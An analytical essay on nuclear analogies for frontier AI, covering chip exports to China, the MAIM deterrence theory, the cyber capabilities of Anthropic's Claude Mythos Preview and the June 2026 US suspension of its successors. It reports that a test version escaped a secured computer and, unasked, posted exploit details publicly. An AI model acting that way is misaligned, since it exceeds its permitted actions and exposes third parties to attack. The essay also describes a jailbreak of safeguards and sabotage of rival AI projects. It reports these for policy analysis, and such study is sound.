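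In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Two senior House Democrats protested that the sales would give a rival an advantage (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). On 20 January 2026, exactly a year after R1's release, Amodei criticized the sales in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "I think this is crazy," he said. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

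Many reports left out the end of Amodei's sentence, in which he imagined the seller bragging that "Boeing made the casings" (eWeek, *Davos 2026*, 2026). This was a joke about the main argument for the sales, that they strengthen American influence by getting other countries to build on American technology. He also questioned this argument directly, according to Analytics India Magazine (2026). He was more worried about strategic advantage than about any single attack. Brussels Report says he asked people to imagine a data centre containing the equivalent of 100 million people, all smarter than any Nobel laureate and all under one country's control.

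Siegler, in *AI Am Become Death*, objects that North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and that the remark compares the chips to weapons when the AI that runs on them is supposed to be the danger. The second objection is more serious, because a chip is closer to enriched uranium, or to the centrifuge that enriches it, than to a finished bomb. China also already had capable AI companies and its own chip industry, so selling centrifuges to a country with a working but smaller nuclear programme would have been a more accurate comparison.

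In May 2025, well before Davos, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that export controls had failed, because they had spurred on Chinese chipmakers while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 to 50 percent. That month Nvidia also accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales", after Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. The two companies became partners in November 2025, when Nvidia and Microsoft announced a joint investment of up to $15 billion in Anthropic, so Amodei was criticising one of his own investors. That makes his remark more credible, although he also had a commercial reason to want his Chinese competitors short of chips.

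Brussels Report doubts that restrictions work for long, citing what Chinese scientists had achieved by December 2025. That month Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of chip-printing machine that only ASML sells, though it had not yet made a working chip. Reuters' sources called the secretive, state-run effort China's version of the Manhattan Project. The name fits this effort better than it fits Genesis.

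### What a lead in chips is worth

Amodei said in Davos that the United States was "many years ahead" of China in making chips. The same day, Hassabis said Chinese AI was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). If both were right, a lead of many years in chips, the scarce material, had given the United States a lead of only months in AI.

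The gap was still small at the end of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. By contrast, countries without enriched uranium or plutonium have always been more than three months away from a bomb.

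One reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek demonstrated it when it released R1, using about 800,000 examples made with its large models to teach six small ones to reason. A developer can distil a rival's model as a customer of that rival, whereas buying electricity from a reactor does not enable anyone to enrich uranium. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling rivals' models on an "industrial scale". How much it helped them is disputed. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

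Supporters of chip controls still have good arguments. The gap might be smaller without the controls, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. A three-month lead also represents more progress when models are improving twice as fast. And chips determine how many copies of a model can run, so China could match the best American model and still run only a fraction of the 100 million geniuses Amodei described. On this evidence, chip controls are better at limiting how much AI a country can use than how good that AI is, whereas uranium controls can keep a country from having any bomb.

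### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A country that is behind could also attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility and uses it to argue against an AI Manhattan Project, whose supporters assume that China would watch the United States pursue permanent superiority and do nothing. Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. It works as follows:

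1. A government with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI instead, the rivals would be in danger anyway.
2. Rival governments know this, so they spy on one another's AI projects.
3. When a government sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence, it sabotages the project. It starts covertly, for instance by spoiling a training run, and can move on to open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.
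4. Every government can foresee this. It expects an attempt to fail at great expense, so it doesn't make one.

The threat is mutual because the United States and China could each attack the other. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, proponents predict that this will become the default as governments recognize the possibility.

Despite its similar name, MAIM differs from MAD in threatening to prevent an attack rather than to retaliate after one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They say critics are wrong to demand reliable retaliation, or proof of who carried out an attack, because sabotage can deter a government that never learns who did it. They also argue that MAIM would need to last only some years, until governments could verify one another's restraint, whereas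 MAD has had to prevent nuclear war for most of a century.

The two also differ in what a government has to detect. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, and nobody mistakes it for ordinary business. Under MAIM a government has to recognise a dangerous research project, and R1 is an example of how hard that can be. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a report that R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Counting China's chips and data centres would not have revealed the advance, because much of it was in algorithms. The opposite error is also possible. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and recommend an attack. If each side fears that the other might make this mistake, each has a reason to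 strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their theory. That is true, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes mistakes more dangerous. Their better answer is that MAIM includes remedies, such as inspections and regular talks about which activities each side finds threatening. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that this is circular, because a government is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

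### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, because superintelligence might follow too soon for anyone to respond. It also expects governments to approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections leave months or years to respond, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. They point out that American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

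METR's measurements at Anthropic support MIRI on this point. AI was already speeding up the company's research but could not do it alone, and METR could measure the speed-up only roughly, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from outside before deciding whether to risk a war over it.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question the last step of the theory. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it has little reason to give up first. If it thinks its project has a one in ten chance of surviving sabotage, the expected value of trying is positive as long as the prize is worth more than ten times the cost of the attempt. A government that believes the prize is world dominance would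 almost certainly value it that highly.

Raising the penalty for an attempt would require threatening more than the project itself. MIRI describes this as a shift from deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes it painful even if it succeeds. Punishment carries a greater risk of escalation. MIRI doubts that denial would be enough, since developers can restart a spoiled training run from the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached.

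Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence. Sabotage and the threat of it would force a rival to spend money on protection, and could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" implies, and it gives a government less reason to stay out of the race.

Governments would also have to be willing to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that past sabotage has mostly happened during wars and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants before its first bomb test in 1964 and decided against it. Iran is the stronger precedent for MAIM, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Sabotaging its nuclear programme also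 took more than one attempt. After Stuxnet, the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in early 2026.

### Exposed or protected data centres

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to do that to AI projects. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues also warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

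The dispute leads to opposite advice about data centres. Supporters of MAIM want governments not to protect them so heavily that a rival feels shut out, and to build them away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, and they too cite the Cold War.

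Both sides can find support there because the superpowers protected their missiles in hardened silos and submarines, but signed a treaty in 1972 that left most of their cities undefended. A data centre is like both the missile and the city, since it produces the threatening capability and is also what its owner fears losing. Protecting it makes a surprise attack less tempting, but also removes the threat that was supposed to discourage a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that only the threat of missile strikes would remain if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by other means.

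Mazarr prefers resilience because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no government faces a single moment when it must attack or lose. He would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think a fully automated research effort could advance so quickly that rivals would have no time to catch up. In that case, a rival would have a strong reason to break its promise.

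## Claude Mythos Preview, the model called a nuclear bomb

Most of the argument about MAIM concerns AI that nobody has built, but in April 2026 governments had a finished model to worry about. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's reason, given in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

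### What Anthropic found

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that could let an outsider do something its makers never intended. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the top of the usual tests, so Anthropic's security team tried it on real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies of the model searched widely used programs for flaws and another copy then judged whether each report was real and important. The team looked for zero-days, which are flaws nobody has reported, partly because the model could not have memorised them.

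They found thousands of flaws that they rated high-severity or critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let anyone crash a machine remotely. A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times, though Anthropic didn't consider it critical. The model also wrote exploits, including one that gave a stranger complete control of a machine running FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. It failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw in the kind of software that separates cloud customers from one another.

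Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Programmers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published digital fingerprints of some reports, which would let it prove later that it had already written them, but nobody could judge the reports' quality from the fingerprints. Better evidence came from security contractors, who reviewed 198 reports for Anthropic and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases.

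Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A government trying to prevent such a capability would have no separate weapons programme to look for, because the same training improves both programming and hacking.

### What the 72.4 percent measures

The most quoted number about Mythos Preview comes from a much narrower test, described in Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and risks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Anthropic sorted them into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five attempts starting from each group, or 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to run its own code and copy a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times (72.4 percent)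 and gained partial control in 29 more attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the success rate fell to 4.4 percent, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the system card's chapter on hacking.

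The model exploited four different flaws, and it succeeded so often because it recognised the two best ones almost wherever it started. Krishnan presents the figure as a success rate on known vulnerabilities in general, which makes it sound as if the model could exploit about three flaws in every four. Recognising the best flaws is still a valuable skill for an attacker, and Opus 4.6 hardly ever managed to use the same two, though it also had them available.

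Another of Anthropic's tests depends less on luck with a couple of flaws. Anthropic runs each model on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single level 3, while Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully updated targets.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Automated monitors checked for misuse but did not block any requests, because the partners needed to make requests that would look suspicious coming from anyone else. Anthropic hoped to offer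 models this capable to everybody eventually, and planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

Limiting the model to a group only made sense as a head start, because Anthropic warned in its announcement that "it will not be long" before others had similar models. Keeping the model inside the group also proved difficult. By 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had accessed a version of it.

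During a test of an earlier version of the model, a simulated user told it to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

### Britain's tests

Britain was the only other country to get access, so its AI Security Institute (AISI) provided the main independent check. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking complete control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding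 in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Another outside tester, whose results appear in the system card, found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

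Mythos Preview got stuck in a second British simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. A newer version finished it in three of ten attempts in May and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

### Krishnan's argument about coercion

Krishnan studies AI-enabled hacking at Harvard's Belfer Center and is an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve. He compares Mythos to the bomb because he expects it to change who can coerce whom. His argument has five steps:

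1. Nuclear weapons let a state coerce other states that it would once have had to defeat in battle.
2. Mythos promises nearly anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments had until recently.
3. Criminals and foreign governments will have similar models within six to eighteen months, an estimate he credits to Anthropic.
4. Defenders can't fix software that quickly, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender must fix them all.
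5. The United States therefore faces "chaotic asymmetry" and has to reorganise its defences before it arrives.

The first step is open to doubt. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2013 that nuclear states' demands succeed no more often than those of other states. Nuclear weapons have been much more effective at preventing attacks than at winning concessions.

The second step has a larger problem. A nuclear threat still works after the other side has heard it, but a threat to use a particular software flaw shows the victim what to fix. Hackers therefore tend to attack first and make demands afterwards, as ransomware gangs do when they lock a company's files and ask for payment. Krishnan's own example, the 2021 attack on the American fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline, began with a stolen password and needed no zero-day. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*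 (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that much of the real harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched.

So a shortage of zero-days never held most criminals back, but a shortage of skilled people may have, and Krishnan has a good point there. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a serious exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The AISI results suggest that an untrained attacker using the model would do best against poorly defended targets, which include many hospitals and water companies. More people could then extort a hospital, though very few of them could coerce a government.

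In support of the fourth step, Krishnan calls the 1 percent of flaws fixed "a stark indictment" of how the industry handles disclosure. But Anthropic announced that figure only weeks after finding the flaws, and it was having people check the most serious reports before sending them to the programmers who could fix the flaws. Carlini and colleagues say the figure was so low partly because this process is long.

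An attacker also needs more than one flaw. Getting into a network is only one of many steps, and a defender can stop the attack by catching any later one. Krishnan is more convincing about installing patches than about writing them. Nobody can easily update a pacemaker inside a patient or shut down a nuclear reactor for each new patch, and most water utilities have no security team to install patches.

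Krishnan wants to give one senior official authority over every agency involved and to make sharing information about flaws compulsory. His precedents are regulators that can ground a fleet of aircraft or make nuclear plants monitor their computers continuously. These powers are ordinary safety regulation for dangerous industries and don't resemble arms control. He also cites hackers' 2017 leak of US National Security Agency tools, which is a much closer precedent for what he fears than Hiroshima. Others used the tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which shut down hospitals and did $10 billion of damage.

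### Central banks, ministers and "weapons tests"

Financial officials reacted fastest. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the country's largest banks to discuss the model, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials* (2026). The Bank of England's governor said publicly that Anthropic might be able to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open". European Central Bank officials quietly asked banks how well protected they were. Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

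Two weeks after the launch, a New York Times article collected many of these reactions. The article, which appeared in the Miami Herald as *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, said that major AI breakthroughs were beginning to function "less like product launches and more like weapons tests", because most countries wanted to understand the technology and what protection they needed.

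This describes the reactions well. Governments questioned their experts, asked for access and worried about falling behind, much as they did after nuclear tests. The Times also noted that AI has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and no shared inspections. But a foreign government can measure a nuclear test for itself. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust, before Moscow had said anything. In April 2026, a government without access to Mythos had to rely on Anthropic's statements and Britain's report. The European Commission had met the company at least three times without getting access, and Germany's cybersecurity agency got only a conversation with Anthropic's staff in San Francisco.

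The launch also differed from a weapons test in that Anthropic, along with its warning, gave others access to the model so that they could strengthen their defences.

Other writers used the nuclear comparison more loosely. A press commentary of 1 May, reproduced in CUHK's *Now, only damage control is possible* (2026), called Mythos "the nuclear version of generative AI" and argued that technologies can be dangerous merely by existing. That argument would apply to almost any powerful model, whatever its test scores.

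### How the wording grew

Some of the most alarming statements about Mythos grew stronger when repeated. The Times reported that one pro-Kremlin outlet had called the model "worse than a nuclear bomb". A machine-written summary attributed this view to Russia, although the Times had reported in the same article that neither Moscow nor Beijing had made a major public statement. China's embassy in Washington said only that it was not familiar with the details.

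The headline of Small (2026), *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision,’* attributes a quotation to Anthropic, but the article makes clear that the words are those of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher and long-standing pessimist about the technology. bne IntelliNews reported that the model had shown it could exploit weaknesses in "major banking systems", but Anthropic's announcement names operating systems and browsers, and mentions banking only as one of the things that depend on software.

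Careful people made mistakes too. Schneier and Lie wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the model had turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks. The 181 were successful attempts, almost all of them using the same two flaws. Many reports also called Mythos "too dangerous" to release, as they had with GPT-2, though the phrase does not appear in Anthropic's announcement.

These changes could happen without anyone lying. A headline has little room for the speaker's name or the conditions of a test, so headline writers tend to keep the strongest words and attribute them to the best-known name. Someone who relies on headlines would think Anthropic had predicted unimaginable weapons and the Kremlin had agreed.

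### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of claims about AI, replied the day after the announcement in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that the test had switched off sandboxing, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He still thought the demonstration proved a need for better regulation and better technical defences.

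Marcus was right about the sandbox in the Firefox test, but Carlini and colleagues also describe an exploit that combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandboxes. In April, they gave no details that outsiders could check. Later tests made the claim easier to assess. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, including one that leaves standard protections on, and found Mythos Preview clearly ahead of other models at developing exploits.

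His claim about open-weight models relied on work by the security company AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the pieces of code relevant to the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open model worked out the whole problem, while another called the code "robust".

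But Fort had already picked out the few lines that mattered and explained some of the background, while Mythos Preview had to find the lines among hundreds of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main reply to the sceptics. After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested whether the models could tell when programmers had fixed the FreeBSD flaw. Only one of the six models got it right every time, and three reported a flaw in the repaired code in every run.

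False alarms are a serious problem in a large program. Suppose one function in 10,000 contains a serious flaw, and a model finds every real flaw but also flags half of the sound functions. Somebody would then have to read about 5,000 mistaken reports for each useful one. Fort accepts this, and argues that the system around the model should catch the errors. In a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, he said critics were confusing his small experiments with AISLE's actual record, which he considers as good as that of Mythos on some heavily tested software. AISLE had reported more than 180 confirmed flaws before the announcement. It also sells a competing service, so it has as much of a commercial interest as Anthropic in how Mythos is judged.

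The best evidence for Fort's side comes from curl, a data-transfer tool used in many other programs. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

Mythos Preview found 271 unknown flaws in Firefox 150, and Mozilla fixed 423 security problems in April, compared with a previous monthly record of 76, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose and finds 271 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities*. Only months earlier, open-source projects had mostly known AI bug reports as "unwanted slop", according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the official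 list of fixes credits Claude with just three numbered flaws. Mozilla often groups many internally discovered bugs under a single number, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict. Mozilla ranked the model with elite human researchers but saw no new kinds of flaw, so people could in principle have found all of them, given enough time.

### Whether Mythos was above trend

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterwards, was about three months ahead. Some people found the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

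AISI's figures are consistent with this. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" the faster rate, but that it was unclear whether the trend had changed or had only jumped once.

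The model was also ahead in general ability, but by less. Anthropic later put it 5.8 points above the trend on the company's combined index. That trend had been rising 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend.

It is much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed, and in May the number was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had just funded up to $100 million worth of searching, and the curl result suggests that older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI thinks the model improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws are serious.

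Marcus was therefore wrong about exploits but may have been right about the discovery of flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about exploits, specifically the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. A seven-month lead is large for AI, but a competitor that kept to the old trend would catch up by November.

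### One company's decision

Bruce Schneier, a leading writer on computer security, doubted that the model was a step change in an interview posted as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*. In an essay with David Lie, he was more generous about Anthropic's motives and treated the decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness. But they objected that a private company was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked a hospital's software, the harm would fall on people "who never had a say".

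Schneier and Lie also doubted that the about fifty organisations with access to the model had the right knowledge. AI models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers, and worse on medical devices or the systems of a small regional bank. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the knowledge the model lacks. They wanted Anthropic to give access to academics and specialists in these fields, and to publish how often the model raised false alarms.

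Wider access would increase the risk of a leak. Anthropic was already investigating a possible one when only a few dozen organisations were involved, and thousands of university researchers would be much harder to supervise. The request for data carries far less risk. Carlini and colleagues had partly answered it, since they concentrated on a type of memory error that an automatic tool can confirm with almost no false alarms, but they gave no such assurance about other types of flaw.

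Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress voted to put atomic energy under a government commission. By contrast, Anthropic briefed two federal agencies before its launch, but no law required it to get their approval. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati told the Times that people should worry about a company's power to restrict access by criteria that are "opaque and unappealable." Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. But a government commission would have had its own bias, and countries outside the United States might have waited even longer for access.

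### The record by December 2026

Competitors caught up at about the speed Krishnan expected, and in some respects sooner. Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Schneier and Lie pointed to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI also withheld from the general public. GPT-5.5, which roughly matched the early version of Mythos Preview, followed within weeks. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it rated only modestly better at hacking and which soon faced restrictions of its own.

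Open-weight models took a little longer. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher used Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, which put them roughly where the best closed models had been when Mythos Preview appeared. That is the early end of the range Krishnan gave. The same month, Anthropic opened its most capable models to security professionals who pass a check, through a programme with three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into it.

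Repairs went well where companies had staff to make them. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI follows disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws around the time of the release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Volunteers and small projects struggled. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a fix rate of about 4 percent seven months after the announcement. Krishnan's complaint about slow repairs was premature in April but looks much stronger on these figures.

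By mid-November, more than 100,000 new software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of them, much the same share as before, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The steady share is only partly reassuring, because it means attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws, and they have had little time to use those from the autumn.

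By December, no known attack using Mythos Preview or a similar model had done damage on the scale of NotPetya. In the year's best-known AI intrusion, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during a test, with no criminal or foreign state involved. Krishnan's eighteen months run until October 2027, so his forecast could still come true.

There may have been no catastrophe because Glasswing fixed the most dangerous flaws in time, because safeguards on the public models stopped most misuse, or because criminals still find it easier to use stolen passwords. The closest thing to a test is GPT-5.5, which has many of the same abilities as Mythos Preview. OpenAI put it on general sale within weeks, and no catastrophe followed. This counts against the idea that releasing Mythos Preview publicly would have brought immediate disaster, though less than it seems to, because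 GPT-5.5 was noticeably worse at exploits, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict its model.

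## The June 2026 model withdrawals and "digital nuclear weapons"

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In June the US government intervened over the model's successors. By then Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, particularly against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to selected customers.

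At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend both versions for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could be sure of complying only by switching both versions off for everyone. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

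### A recall by export control

The department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. These controls also cover sharing restricted technology with a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". American reactor companies have long worked under similar rules and need the Energy Department's permission to share some kinds of know-how with employees from certain countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note to clients titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the letter the first known case of the United States using these powers against a particular frontier model.

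Using a hosted model may not be an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's computers, and only questions and answers cross the border. The Commerce Department had advised for years that people who use software over the internet without downloading it generally don't receive an export. In its statement, Anthropic mentions "national security authorities" but no particular regulation, and doesn't explain how the department dealt with this problem.

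The letter gave no details of the danger either. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

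Much depends on whether the jailbreak was narrow or universal. A narrow one gets a model to answer some forbidden requests in particular circumstances, while a universal one unlocks most of what the safeguards should block. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic admitted that somebody probably would eventually. It had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, which annoyed some customers.

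This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial reason to call the jailbreak minor. Officials may also have known things they would not put in a letter. But if Anthropic described the demonstration accurately, Fable 5 did something programmers ask such models to do every day.

The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. It first let a small circle of American partners use Mythos 5 again, according to *Digital nuclear weapons*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Bursa. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter. This order is reasonable even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, because a company can vet a small group of partners but has to rely on safeguards when a model is public.

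Bursa reports that officials had a new procedure for validating OpenAI's partners during the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which lasted from 26 June to 9 July at the government's request. OpenAI's customers waited thirteen days for a new product, whereas Anthropic's lost one they were already using. If a government wants time to examine a model, a request before launch is much less disruptive than a recall afterwards.

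### What the recall could protect

If the jailbreak had fully opened up Fable 5's hacking abilities, anyone with an account would have had roughly the abilities that Anthropic reserved for chosen users of Mythos 5. Officials had reason to be nervous. That month the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform both hacking and defence within months. *CIA Issues AI-Powered Nuclear Weapons Warning* (Slavo, 2026) relays the warning via the Russian outlet RT. A mistaken recall is also reversible, since officials with incomplete evidence can have a hosted model switched off, investigate, and let it back on.

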